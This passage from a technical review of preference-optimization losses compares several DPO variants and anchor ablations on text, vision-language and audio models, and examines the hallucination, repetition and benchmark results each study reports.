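With a weight of 0.95, chosen answers were far more probable than under DPO, as measured by perplexity. Yet that model scored 6.44 on MT-Bench and the DPO model 6.51, so the higher probability made almost no difference to judged quality. A weight of 0.9 scored 6.74, but it was one of 16 settings, of which seven beat DPO. For Qwen 2-7B, three of 16 did. Yang, Jiang and colleagues also report that DPO-Shift wins direct comparisons with DPO when the weight is close to one. But the judge in those comparisons sees the dataset's reference answer and rewards closeness to it, which favours a loss that keeps the model near such answers.

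**Gate-DPO**, from Mouiche and Bahi, sets the weight pair by pair. They argue that pushing down a rejected answer is useful while the model might still write it, and harmful once it has become very improbable. At that point, the extra push mostly moves probability towards whatever the model already favours, which researchers call the squeezing effect. Their weight is

$$w = \sigma\big(\alpha(s - \tau)\big)$$

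where *s* is either the geometric mean of the rejected answer's token probabilities or the probability at the lowest tenth of its tokens. For the geometric mean they set α = 50 and τ = 0.10. A typical token probability of 0.3 then gives a weight of almost one, 0.10 gives 0.5, and 0.05 gives 0.08. For the lowest tenth, with τ = 0.005, the weight can't drop below 0.44, so that version never comes close to a pure anchor.

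The gate also keeps the gradient on the chosen answer from vanishing. Suppose the chosen reward is −1 and the rejected reward is −5. DPO's gradient weight is then 0.018, so training on this pair has nearly stopped. With *w* = 0.1, the weight is 0.62 on the chosen answer's gradient and 0.06 on the rejected answer's, so the update is close to supervised training on the chosen answer.

Mouiche and Bahi trained Pythia-410M, a small language model, on 5,000 pairs from Anthropic's dataset of human preferences between chatbot replies. They measured how the log probabilities of answers changed from their values before this training, including answers unrelated to the prompt's pair.

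| Loss | Growth of the gap between answers | Change, chosen | Change, unrelated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 14.5 | −11.9 | −27.6 |
| DPO-Shift | 14.8 | −10.6 | −25.1 |
| Cal-DPO, which pulls implicit rewards towards a fixed target | 7.8 | +1.0 | −3.0 |
| Gate-DPO, geometric mean | 8.5 | +1.2 | −1.4 |
| Gate-DPO, lowest tenth | 8.9 | +1.3 | −3.9 |

Under DPO, the chosen, rejected and unrelated answers all lost probability, while the log probability of the model's own top choice rose by 5.9. This is direct evidence of where the lost probability goes, though only for one small text model. Gate-DPO raised the chosen answers' probability in all eight combinations of four models and two datasets. The problem it solves varies widely in size. Under plain DPO, LLaMA-7B's chosen answers lost just 0.06 on the Anthropic data and gained 1.13 on UltraFeedback.

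The evidence that people would prefer the resulting answers is weak. GPT-4 and GPT-5.4 judged replies to 30 prompts, and the gated versions beat their ungated counterparts in all 32 comparisons, with win rates of 52.0% to 68.7%. But the comparisons share the same prompts, so they are not independent, and with 30 prompts the sampling error is about nine points.

**CW-DPO** is the version for vision-language models, with "CW" for "cooling-weighted". Zhang, Cai and colleagues, in *Dynamics-Aware Preference Optimization for Vision-Language Models*, a CVPR 2026 paper, give much the same diagnosis and compute the weight from the average log probability per token of the rejected answer:

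$$w = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\bar\ell(y_l) - \ell_{\text{floor}}}{\tau}\right)$$

A rejected answer counts as easy when its typical token log-probability is below the floor, and τ sets how gradually the weight changes around that point. With a floor of log 0.1 and τ of 0.5, for example, a rejected answer with a typical token probability of 0.5 gets a weight of 0.96, and one with a probability of 0.01 gets a weight of 0.01.

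Training has two stages. The first uses 75% of the data to teach the model the correct answers by ordinary fine-tuning. It adds a penalty λ max(0, *C* − NLL) to the loss, where NLL is the average negative log probability of some wrong answers. The paper describes the penalty as keeping wrong answers from losing too much probability. As printed, the formula pushes their probability down until NLL reaches *C*, then has no effect, so it doesn't prevent a further fall. The resulting model becomes the reference model for the second stage, which trains on the remaining data with the weighted loss. In this stage, GPT-4o makes each rejected caption by changing a small detail of the correct one, such as turning a boy's blue sweater red.

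Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-72B and averaged five runs. CIDEr measures how closely captions, here of COCO photographs, match those written by people. MMMU and MMBench are sets of questions about images.

| Training | CIDEr | MMMU accuracy | MMBench accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 128.8 | 70.2% | 84.9% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 136.5 | 71.8% | 86.2% |
| DPO | 136.9 | 71.1% | 84.9% |
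| CW-DPO | 142.6 | 74.6% | 89.6% |
| CW-DPO with a constant weight | 141.5 | 73.6% | 88.3% |
| CW-DPO without the first stage | 137.6 | 71.8% | 86.3% |

The adaptive weight accounts for only a small part of the gain over DPO. Replacing it with a constant lowers CIDEr by 1.1 points, out of a total gain of 5.7, and lowers the score on each question set by about one point. Removing the first stage reduces scores much more. Zhang and colleagues also found that CW-DPO changed the model's output distribution about a third as much as DPO did and left its confidence better calibrated, which suggests more stable training.

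The gains on the question sets suggest better answers about images, but the paper's main results include no hallucination benchmark. Pairs that differ in a single visible detail could also teach a model to use the image, regardless of the weighting.

### Changes to the overall target

Im and colleagues protect the two answers together. Their penalty holds the pair's total probability at its reference level:

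$$\mathcal{R} = \lambda\left(\log\frac{\bar\pi_\theta(y_w) + \bar\pi_\theta(y_l)}{\bar\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w) + \bar\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right)^2$$

Here π̄ is the geometric mean of an answer's token probabilities. Without this adjustment for length, a slight difference in length would let one answer dominate the sum. Im and colleagues see the normalizing term *Z*, which DPO cancels out, as the missing constraint. Two answers are too few to estimate *Z*, so the method keeps the sum of the pair's π̄ values constant instead.

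Suppose both answers have a typical token probability of 0.6 under the reference model. If training raises the chosen answer to 0.7 and lowers the rejected one to 0.5, there is no penalty, since the total stays at 1.2. If they fall to 0.4 and 0.2, the penalty is 0.48λ. Unlike the anchor and the supervised term, this term also penalizes a rise in both, so any increase for the chosen answer has to come mostly from a decrease for the rejected one.

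Conserving the two answers' combined probability is the wrong goal if both answers are bad. In the earlier example where both answers invented a rider, DPO's intended solution cut that probability from 0.80 to 0.20. A penalty that conserves the total would resist this drop, as the anchor did.

The penalty contributes to the improvement Im and colleagues report. AlpacaEval scores were lower when they removed it by setting λ to zero and kept the length adjustment to DPO's own term.

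The loss from Pipano and colleagues, SquaredPO, takes the place of DPO's pairwise term and needs no extra one. It follows from their replacement function, (log *t*)²/2. Let ℓ be the change in an answer's log probability since the start of training. The loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SquaredPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,\ell_w e^{-\ell_w} - \beta\,\ell_l e^{-\ell_l}\big)$$

This loss multiplies each ℓ in DPO by *e*^−ℓ, which Pipano and colleagues describe as a β that adapts to the answer and grows when its probability falls. If the rejected answer's log probability drops by 4, it contributes 218β to the margin, compared with 4β in DPO. With β = 0.1, the loss is then close to zero, so further training has little effect on either answer's probability. For the chosen answer, ℓ*e*^−ℓ peaks at ℓ = 1, so once the answer is 2.7 times as probable as before, further gains increase the loss.

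But the loss still depends on a difference, so the probabilities of both answers can fall together. If the chosen answer's log probability drops by 2 and the rejected answer's by 3, SquaredPO's loss at β = 0.1 is 0.01, while DPO's is 0.64. This fits the smaller but real falls that Pipano and colleagues measured. They also report that SquaredPO is more robust to over-optimization and competitive with DPO on the text benchmarks AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench.

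### The losses compared on the same data

Pang and colleagues tested several of these remedies on the same model and dataset. They trained Llama-3-8B, already fine-tuned on conversations, on UltraFeedback. They then had GPT-4.1 compare its answers with GPT-4-Turbo's on the 805 AlpacaEval 2 questions.

| Training | Length-corrected win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond fine-tuning | 3.73% | 10.19% |
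| DPO | 9.37% | 16.77% |
| Cal-DPO | 4.56% | 7.45% |
| DPO plus supervised term | 4.25% | 8.45% |
| DPO-Positive | 4.53% | 4.04% |
| DPO on the 50% of pairs selected by CHES score | 6.16% | 11.93% |
| DPO on the 90% of pairs selected by CHES score | 8.13% | 13.91% |
| MixDPO | 14.42% | 36.65% |

Every established remedy did worse than plain DPO. The gap is within the noise for the 90% filter but not for the three modified losses, given that the standard error of DPO's raw win rate is 1.3 points. Cal-DPO had raised the probability of chosen answers in Mouiche and Bahi's experiment, though with a much smaller model. Pang and colleagues report win rates but not the probabilities of chosen answers, so it's unclear from their table whether the remedies failed to protect those probabilities or protected them without improving the win rate. They also don't state the strength of the added terms.

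MixDPO, the paper's own method, sorts pairs by the gap between the two answers' quality ratings, trains with DPO on the pairs with larger gaps, and then switches to supervised training on the 7,387 pairs with the smallest gaps. Its lead depends on that cut-off. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 1.5, so that about half the pairs get supervised training, reduced the raw win rate from 36.65% to 2.61%. On Arena-Hard, another set of chat questions, MixDPO scored lower than plain DPO, at 16.6% against 20.4%.

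UltraFeedback's chosen answers seem to be poor training targets for this model. When Pang and colleagues trained it on all of them with supervised training alone, its length-corrected win rate fell to 0.27%, well below the starting point. A term that keeps such answers probable is therefore likely to hold the model back, though it would not if the chosen answers were careful corrections.

Im and colleagues compared an overlapping set of losses on three other models, again with UltraFeedback, and tuned each loss on an older version of AlpacaEval. Each cell shows the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2, then the average change in points on seven general tests.

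| Training | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | OLMo-7B-SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.2% | 18.8% | 4.5% |
| DPO | 23.7%, −2.80 | 21.7%, −3.25 | 9.0%, −1.58 |
| DPO plus supervised term | 20.1%, +3.88 | 4.1%, +0.53 | 2.7%, −4.89 |
| DPO-Positive | 18.2%, +0.81 | 15.9%, +1.38 | 4.4%, +1.28 |
| DPO with pair-total penalty | 25.5%, −0.98 | 25.0%, +3.04 | 9.9%, +0.72 |

DPO-Positive preserved general skill on all three models, but none of them wrote better answers than before training. Only the pair-total penalty, the team's own method, beat DPO on both measures for every model. It may do better than the other remedies because it lets the chosen answer's probability rise only as much as the rejected answer's falls.

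None of these losses guarantees a minimum probability for the chosen answer. Each one changes the balance of gradients during training, and strong enough gradients from other pairs can still lower that probability.

| Loss | What it protects | Hard or soft | Baseline | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward anchor (mDPO) | Chosen answer | Soft, pulls on both sides of the baseline | Reference model | Images |
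| DPO-Positive | Chosen answer | Soft, inactive at or above the baseline | Reference model | Text only |
| DPO plus supervised term | Chosen answer | Soft, constant pull | None | Text and images |
| APO-zero | Chosen answer | Soft, strongest at the baseline | Reference model | Text only |
| APO-down | Neither answer, lowers both | Soft | Reference model | Text only |
| DPO-Shift | Chosen answer, indirectly | Soft, same weight for every pair | Reference model | Text only |
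| Gate-DPO | Chosen answer, by sparing improbable rejected ones | Soft, set pair by pair | Reference model and a threshold on token probability | Text only |
| CW-DPO | Chosen answer, by sparing improbable rejected ones | Soft, set pair by pair | Model after the first stage and a threshold on log probability | Images |
| Pair-total penalty | Combined probability of both answers | Soft, resists rises and falls | Reference model | Text only |
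| SquaredPO | Both answers, from large changes | Soft | Reference model | Text only |

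## Ablation experiments: training vision-language models without the anchor

Several teams have run ablation experiments on the reward anchor, in which they train again on the same data without it and compare the results. In the image experiments, removing the anchor usually raised hallucination rates a little, and in one case it made endless repetition far more common. The anchor affected accuracy most in an audio study with one-letter answers, where it works much like ordinary supervised training.

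### The anchor and the image-contrast term in mDPO

Wang and colleagues ran their ablation on Bunny-v1.0-3B, a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters. They trained it with each version of the loss on the same 10,000 preference pairs, for three passes through the data, with β = 0.1 and equal weights on the loss terms. They used LoRA, which freezes a model's original weights and trains a small set of added ones. The damaged image was a random crop of the original.

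| Training | MMHalBench score (0 to 6) | MMHalBench hallucination rate | Object HalBench, descriptions with a hallucination | Object HalBench, hallucinated share of objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.11 | 58% | 43.0% | 8.9% |
| DPO | 2.28 | 56% | 44.3% | 7.6% |
| DPO and anchor | 2.36 | 53% | 40.3% | 7.1% |
| DPO and image contrast | 2.50 | 48% | 34.3% | 5.7% |
| All three terms (mDPO) | 2.96 | 42% | 27.0% | 4.6% |

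Adding the anchor to DPO alone raised the MMHalBench score by only 0.08, but adding it when the image-contrast term was already present raised the score by 0.46. The image-contrast term alone improved on DPO by 0.22. If the two terms worked independently, their separate gains would add up to a score of 2.58. The full loss scored 2.96, so 0.38 of its total gain of 0.68 appeared only when both terms were present.

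This interaction is weaker in the hallucination rates. If the effects were independent, the rates would be 45% on MMHalBench and 30.3% on Object HalBench descriptions. With the full loss, they were 42% and 27.0%.

The interaction could be due to chance. If individual MMHalBench scores have a standard deviation of about 2, the average over 96 questions has a standard error of about 0.2. The interaction combines four such averages, so its standard error would be about 0.4, as large as the interaction. The true error is probably somewhat smaller because all the models answered the same questions. There is better evidence that the anchor helps when combined with image contrast. The anchor cut the number of Object HalBench descriptions with a hallucination from 103 to 81 out of 300, a drop of about twice the sampling error.

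An interaction between the image-contrast term and the anchor would fit the gradient example, in which the first slightly lowered the chosen answer's probability and the second more than made up for it. But Wang and colleagues give only benchmark results for the four runs. They say that the probability of chosen answers often fell under DPO, without reporting by how much, so the ablation can't confirm that the anchor worked by raising that probability again.

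Other design choices mattered about as much as the anchor. When the team kept all three terms but used a crop covering 20–50% of the image instead of 0–20%, 33.7% of descriptions contained a hallucination, almost the same as without the anchor. With an unrelated image in place of the crop, 40.7% did.

They also tried anchoring more than the chosen answer. One version added a term that pushes the rejected answer's reward below zero, and another also pushed the chosen answer's reward below zero when the image was damaged.

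| Anchored rewards | MMHalBench score | MMHalBench hallucination rate | Object HalBench, descriptions with a hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen answer | 2.96 | 42% | 27.0% |
| Chosen and rejected answers | 2.98 | 39% | 29.3% |
| Chosen and rejected answers, and chosen answer with damaged image | 2.85 | 40% | 34.7% |

The extra anchors brought no clear benefit. With all of them in place, Object HalBench descriptions were about as bad as with no anchor, possibly because the last anchor lowers the probability of the same words that the original anchor makes more likely. The two images share content, so these effects probably cancel in part.

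In a separate control, the team removed every image from the preference data. The model trained with plain DPO then scored about as well on MMHalBench as it had with the images, or slightly better. This suggests that DPO was mostly teaching the model preferences it could learn from the text alone.

About half of the overall gain from DPO to full mDPO came from the 12 MMHalBench questions with a false premise, like the one about the motorcycle's rider. The average score on these questions rose from 1.50 under DPO to 4.17 under mDPO. On questions about an object's attributes and about the environment, mDPO scored slightly lower than DPO. The ablation has no breakdown by question type, so it is unclear which loss term led the model to reject false premises.

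The full method also made the model mention less. On AMBER, the share of answers with a hallucination was 58.9% after DPO and 37.7% after mDPO, while coverage fell from 74.1% to 67.4%. The improvement over DPO was smaller on a second model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, whose MMHalBench score was 2.14 after DPO and 2.39 after mDPO. Wang and colleagues did not repeat the ablation on that model.

### Repetition without the anchor

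Yang and colleagues tested the anchor in a different training method, OPA-DPO, on the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA-1.5. LLaVA first answers a set of questions about images, and GPT-4V corrects the hallucinations with as few changes as possible. The team then fine-tunes LLaVA with supervised training on these corrected answers and on good answers from an existing dataset. The fine-tuned model serves as the reference model for preference training.

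The preference loss has the same three parts as mDPO's, but the image-contrast term has a weight of 0.2, and the damaged image is the original with 30% of its pixels masked. Training used 4,800 examples. The team removed the anchor, the image-contrast term, or both, and tested each resulting model on the 1,004 AMBER images.

| Model and loss | AMBER hallucinated share of objects | AMBER answers with a hallucination | Coverage | Answers that repeat without ending |
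|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, full loss | 2.2% | 11.6% | 47.9% | 0.6% |
| 7B, no anchor | 2.3% | 13.2% | 45.6% | 6.7% |
| 7B, no image contrast | 5.1% | 15.4% | 50.7% | 15.7% |
| 7B, neither | 4.2% | 16.2% | 50.4% | 15.1% |
| 13B, full loss | 2.4% | 12.8% | 48.3% | 0.8% |
| 13B, no anchor | 2.4% | 13.5% | 48.5% | 4.6% |
| 13B, no image contrast | 3.2% | 16.9% | 53.1% | 17.1% |
| 13B, neither | 3.5% | 16.7% | 52.9% | 15.9% |

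Removing the anchor barely changed the hallucination figures, but many more answers got stuck in repetitive loops. The number rose from about 6 to about 67 for the smaller model and from about 8 to about 46 for the larger one.

The team's other tests help separate this effect from noise. They varied the share of masked pixels from 10% to 70% for the 7B model, a change they considered minor. Repetition stayed between 0.2% and 0.6%, the share of answers with a hallucination between 11.6% and 12.5%, and coverage between 45.6% and 47.9%. Without the anchor, repetition rose by many times this variation, but hallucination rose by only slightly more than it varied in these tests, and coverage fell by no more than it varied.

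However, the anchor reduced repetition only when the image-contrast term was also present. Without that term, both models produced slightly more looping answers with the anchor than without it. In the mDPO scores, the anchor also helped mainly when combined with the image-contrast term.

Too much image contrast also caused repetition, even with the anchor in place.

| Weight of image contrast | Repetition, 7B | Repetition, 13B |
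|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.7% | 17.1% |
| 0.1 | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| 0.2 | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| 0.5 | 5.3% | 2.6% |
| 1.0 | 20.8% | 7.9% |

mDPO uses a weight of 1.0. At that weight, the 7B model had its lowest hallucination rates on two benchmarks, with hallucinations in 9.3% of AMBER answers and 9.7% of Object HalBench descriptions. But a fifth of its AMBER answers looped, and coverage fell to 43.5%. On MMHalBench, its score was 2.26, compared with 2.83 at a weight of 0.2, and its hallucination rate was 59%, compared with 45%. Choosing the weight by the AMBER and Object HalBench hallucination rates alone would therefore have selected the most broken model.

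It isn't clear why the models loop. An answer stops when the model writes an end token, and Yang and colleagues observed that looping answers never reach one. In the toy model of Yuan and colleagues, tokens that both answers share after their first difference lose probability. Both answers in a pair finish with the end token, so DPO might make it less likely. The anchor raises the probability of every token in the chosen answer, including the end token, and could counter this. But if this were the explanation, the anchor should also help without image contrast, and it didn't. The paper does not report the end token's probability, which would test the idea directly.

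The team generated all answers by always taking the most likely next token. This makes the results reproducible, but it causes loops more often than random sampling does, so the repetition rates may overstate what users would see. Repetition also occurs under plain DPO in larger training runs, which the next section covers.

### Answers that DPO barely moves

The supervised stage affected hallucination far more than the anchor did. Without the supervised stage, 22.6% of the 7B model's AMBER answers and 27.5% of the 13B model's contained a hallucination, compared with 11.6% and 12.8% with it.

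Yang and colleagues attribute this to "off-policy" chosen answers, meaning answers the reference model would almost never write. Many of GPT-4V's corrections are off-policy. A small training step can multiply the probability of such an answer many times while leaving it unlikely. The margin is then large, so the DPO weight approaches zero and training on the pair effectively stops.

DPO without the supervised stage barely changed the distribution of average log probability per token on 200 answers that GPT-4V had revised heavily. Adding the supervised stage made these answers much more probable. On the 7B model, the average KL divergence per token between the trained and original models was 0.039 after DPO and 0.276 after the supervised stage alone.

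This result may still be consistent with reports that DPO makes chosen answers much less probable, because a drop per token that is too small to see in the plotted distribution can add up to a large drop over a long answer. Yang and colleagues also report that the probability of chosen answers fell and that this made results worse, but they don't give figures for the fall.

*Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion about off-policy data. It points out that DPO's intended solution only reweights what the reference model already writes, so an answer with almost no probability at the start will still have almost none at the end. It also gives an example in which the hallucinated word was still the most likely one after off-policy training. The paper's supporting inequality for a single training step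 is weaker evidence than it looks, because it compares the hallucinated token with correct alternatives but leaves out the token in the training answer, which is the one that training pushes up.

Before DPO begins, OPA-DPO gives the reference model two passes of supervised training on the same answers that the anchor protects. Those answers then resemble the model's own, so by the KL argument their average implicit reward can't rise far above zero. The anchor can therefore do little more than hold the model close to its fine-tuned starting point. That would explain why removing the anchor affected the stability of the output much more than hallucination.

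### One-letter answers in the audio study

The anchor had its largest effect on accuracy in an audio study, in which Cosgrove and colleagues applied the mDPO loss to Qwen2-Audio-7B-Instruct, a model that answers questions about recordings. The ablation used multiple-choice questions from the DCASE 2025 Challenge, an audio-understanding competition, and the model had to reply with a single letter. The rejected answer was a random wrong letter, and the damaged input was silence. The team trained for five passes over the data with β = 0.20.

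| Training | Accuracy on validation questions | Loss from removing the term, in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.0% | |
| All three terms | 71.4% | |
| Without DPO | 70.4% | 1.0 |
| Without the contrast between sound and silence | 68.9% | 2.5 |
| Without the anchor | 64.0% | 7.4 |

Cosgrove and colleagues take the result as evidence that the anchor prevents chosen answers from losing probability. But with one-letter answers, the anchor is close to a supervised term with constant weight, because a letter's implicit reward can rise very little. Even if the untrained model gave the right letter a probability of only 0.05, the anchor's weight could fall only from 0.5 to 0.35. The anchor therefore keeps training the model on the right letter even once there is no longer a loss of probability to prevent.

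The rest of the table supports this reading. Without the DPO term, training never compares the right letter with a wrong one, yet accuracy fell by only one point. The remaining objective was close to supervised training plus a comparison with giving no answer. The study did not include a run with ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the same letters, which would show how much of the anchor's benefit is specific to preference training.

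The validation figures probably also overstate the full loss's accuracy, because the team used the same validation questions to choose β. Neighbouring values gave accuracies 1.4 to 1.7 points lower. With the same kind of damaged audio, the full loss scored 66.7% on the separate test questions, 4.7 points below its validation score. The study reports no ablation on the test questions. It also reports the same accuracy for the untrained model on both sets: 56.0% overall, 39.2% on questions about timing and 62.3% on complex questions. Two different sets of questions are unlikely to match so closely, so one of the baselines may be a copy of the other.

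Training with silence as the damaged input raised accuracy on complex test questions from 62.3% to 75.5%, but on timing questions only from 39.2% to 43.1%. Two leading challenge entries scored above 60% on timing, with the help of extra training data. The higher accuracy doesn't establish that the model makes better use of the audio, because some of the gain on complex questions could come from learning what a correct option tends to look like. A control trained without audio, like the no-image control for mDPO, would help to settle this.

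### Newer losses and reasoning models

Liu and colleagues kept the anchor but replaced mDPO's image-contrast term with one that uses two similar images, each with its own chosen answer. For each image, the model learns to prefer that image's answer to the other's. Another term keeps the two preference margins similar. They trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on 21,400 examples and removed each added term in turn.

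| Training | MMHalBench score | MMHalBench hallucination rate | Object HalBench, descriptions with a hallucination | AMBER yes/no accuracy | MMStar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.26 | 56.2% | 56.5% | 71.8% | 33.3 |
| Full loss | 2.89 | 42.7% | 19.5% | 82.6% | 34.8 |
| Without the anchor | 2.39 | 59.4% | 21.6% | 79.5% | 36.2 |
| Without the two-image term | 2.53 | 50.0% | 18.1% | 81.7% | 33.8 |
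| Without the margin term | 2.40 | 54.2% | 21.1% | 82.0% | 34.5 |

Without the anchor, the model hallucinated in more MMHalBench answers than it had before preference training. Removing the anchor lowered the score from 2.89 to 2.39, a drop similar to the one in mDPO. However, removing the margin term lowered it by almost the same amount, and removing the two-image term lowered it by 0.36. Since the loss scores well only with every part in place, it may be finely tuned, or the best run may have been lucky. The differences on Object HalBench are about two points.

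By contrast, the version without the anchor scored highest (36.2) on MMStar, a 1,500-question test of general visual skills. The difference from the full loss is within sampling error, but the result does not suggest that the anchor protected general ability in this experiment.

*IRIS* (2026), another method for reducing hallucination, reports that its anchor helped preserve general instruction following. On LLaVA-Bench, which tests this ability, the base model scored 55.7, the full method 56.4, and the version without the anchor 52.3. The version without the anchor still hallucinated less than the base model. Its losses were concentrated in complex questions, where it scored 48.5, the full method 57.5, and the base model 64.8, so the anchor prevented only part of the decline. On conversation questions, the version without the anchor scored slightly higher than the full method.

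*Seeing Through the Chain* (2026) reports an ablation on a reasoning model, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. Fang, Li and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model, Orsta-R1, on 20,000 examples. To make the chosen answers, a stronger model corrected hallucinations in Orsta-R1's reasoning. The rejected answers included reasoning that the model wrote with part of the image masked, or after an instruction to make things up. The anchor applied both to the reasoning alone and to the reasoning together with the final answer.

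| Training | Image descriptions with a hallucination | Hallucinated share of objects | Sentences with a hallucination, judged by a GPT-4-series model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7% | 8.5% | 30.6% |
| Full loss | 35.3% | 6.9% | 26.3% |
| Without the anchor | 37.7% | 7.5% | 27.2% |
| Without the term that compares reasoning alone | 37.3% | 7.2% | 28.8% |
| Without the term that compares reasoning and answer together | 39.7% | 8.1% | 29.4% |

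The anchor contributed a little on every measure, but less than either comparison term on the sentence measure. The gap in the first column is 7 descriptions out of 300.

The size of the effect may depend on the other terms in the loss. In mDPO, the audio study and the loss from Liu and colleagues, one term lowers the probability of the chosen answer's words when the model receives a different input, and the anchor may offset that term's side effect on the intact input. Fang and colleagues have no such term, and Yang and colleagues give theirs a weight of only 0.2. Removing the anchor worsened hallucination less in these two studies. The studies also differ in their models and data, so this explanation remains a conjecture. A single team could test it by removing the anchor at several weights of the image-contrast term.

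### How reliable the differences are

Four of the studies report the share of image descriptions with a hallucinated object, each measured on about 300 images or prompts.

| Study | Model | Training examples | With anchor | Without anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Bunny-v1.0-3B | 10,000 | 27.0% | 34.3% |
| Yang and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 4,800 | 13.0% | 14.3% |
| Yang and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-13B | 4,800 | 16.3% | 17.3% |
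| Liu and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 21,400 | 19.5% | 21.6% |
| Fang and colleagues | Orsta-R1-7B | 20,000 | 35.3% | 37.7% |

The model with the anchor did better in all five comparisons, which is some evidence of a real benefit. But with 300 descriptions, the sampling error of a difference is about three to four points, and only the gap for Bunny is clearly larger than that. Confirming the smaller gaps would take several thousand descriptions.

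The larger effects come from MMHalBench, where GPT-4 grades the answers, but scores there also vary for reasons unrelated to training. Three of the teams tested the untrained LLaVA-1.5-7B and got scores of 2.01, 2.19 and 2.26, with hallucination rates between 56% and 61%. The teams may have differed in the grader's version or in how they generated answers. The spread of 0.25 is about half the anchor's effect in the studies by Wang and colleagues and Liu and colleagues. Each team presumably used one set-up for all its own models, so the spread overstates the error within a single study, but it shows how sensitive the benchmark is. On Object HalBench, where a program computes the results, the three teams found hallucinations in 54.7% to 56.5% of the same model's descriptions.

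None of the ablations in the table averages over repeated training runs. Two runs with different random seeds can produce models that differ by a point or more, and a larger test set does not reduce this variation. The repetition result is the least likely to be affected, because the increase is large and appears in both sizes of LLaVA. Zhang and colleagues averaged five runs for each row of their CW-DPO results, so repeated runs are feasible in this field.

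The tuning also favours the full loss. Yang and colleagues chose the image-contrast weight of 0.2 with the anchor in place, partly because higher weights caused repetition, and did not search for a new weight after removing the anchor. A lower weight might have worked better without the anchor and caused less repetition. The same objection applies to any ablation that keeps the full method's settings.

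None of the studies in the table reports the implicit reward of chosen answers with and without the anchor, which is the measurement most relevant to likelihood displacement. Liu and colleagues cite their ablation as confirmation that the anchor stops chosen answers from losing probability, but their evidence is benchmark scores. Logging the reward on a few hundred held-out pairs would show whether the anchor kept chosen answers probable, both in the runs where it helped and in those where it made no difference.

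## Mixed preference optimization: absolute and supervised terms at large scale

The ablation studies of the reward anchor used at most about 20,000 training examples. The InternVL team, which develops open vision-language models at Shanghai AI Laboratory, built a set of about three million preference pairs to improve reasoning about images. The team found that DPO on large preference sets could leave a model unable to finish its answers. Its remedy, mixed preference optimization (MPO), adds two terms to DPO: one that scores each answer separately and a supervised term.

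### Answers that never end

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing the Reasoning Ability of Multimodal Large Language Models*, trained InternVL2-8B with plain DPO and could not extract a result from 16.4% of its answers, which consisted of gibberish or repetition. In one example, the model gave its final choice and then kept numbering empty steps until it reached the length limit. The share of answers without an extractable result was 0.4% when they added a supervised term to DPO, and 0.3% with MPO.

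The team also observed likelihood displacement, but the paper does not quantify the fall. It links the repetition to the failure that the Smaug paper describes and that DPO-Positive was meant to prevent.

### Pairs from the model's own answers

About 2.5 million of the pairs concern questions with a checkable result, such as mathematics problems. For each question, the team sampled up to 32 worked solutions from InternVL2 models and paired correct solutions with incorrect ones. Solutions that stated no clear result counted as incorrect, so training on these pairs penalised this failure, which DPO had produced. The rejected answers average 350 tokens and the chosen ones 300.

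The other 750,000 or so pairs have no checkable result, and the team used the model's own answer as the chosen one. To make the rejected answer, they kept the first half of the chosen answer and had the model write the rest without the image, so the second half depends more on the language prior.

Because the chosen answers are the model's own, their average probability can rise only a little. If the reference model answers a question correctly with probability *a*, the KL divergence of its correct answers from all its answers is log(1/*a*), and by the earlier identity the average log ratio of the chosen answers cannot exceed that. If *a* is 0.5, the limit is 0.69, which is an implicit reward of only 0.07 at the team's β of 0.1. For questions without a checkable result, where the chosen answers are unfiltered samples, the limit is zero. A small average fall is therefore normal on such data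 and does not explain the gibberish.

### Three losses in one

The MPO loss, with the weights the team used, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MPO}} = 0.8\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + 0.2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCO}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{sup}}$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCO}} = -\log\sigma(r_w - \delta) - \log\sigma(\delta - r_l), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{sup}} = -\frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid m, q)}{|y_w|}$$

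where |*y_w*| is the number of tokens in the chosen answer. Binary classifier optimization (BCO) judges each answer by its implicit reward. Its loss on the chosen answer has the same form as mDPO's anchor, but mDPO fixes the threshold δ at zero and BCO sets it to a moving average of past rewards. The mirror term pushes the rejected answer's reward below the same threshold.

The moving threshold changes what the term protects. If the average covers both chosen and rejected answers, and all pairs are in the same state from the earlier table (A or B), the threshold settles midway between that state's chosen and rejected rewards.

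| State | Reward, chosen | Reward, rejected | DPO loss | mDPO anchor loss | BCO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | −1 | 0.049 | 0.127 | 0.403 |
| B | −5 | −8 | 0.049 | 5.007 | 0.403 |

If all answers lose probability together and the threshold falls with them, BCO penalizes the drop no more than DPO does. It does penalize a drop in one chosen answer while the others hold steady. For example, if the threshold stays at 0.5, a chosen reward of −5 adds 5.5 to the loss.

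The supervised term has no baseline, so it also opposes a fall in the probability of both answers, but it is weak at first. For a chosen answer of 300 tokens, the term's weight on the gradient of the whole answer's log probability is 1/300. The table compares this weight with the other weights, including the factor β, at the start of training and at a later point where the rewards are −1 and −5 and the threshold is −3.

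| Point in training | DPO, each answer | BCO, each answer | Supervised, chosen only | Total, chosen | Total, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.0400 | 0.0100 | 0.0033 | 0.0533 | 0.0500 |
| Margin of 4 | 0.0014 | 0.0024 | 0.0033 | 0.0072 | 0.0038 |

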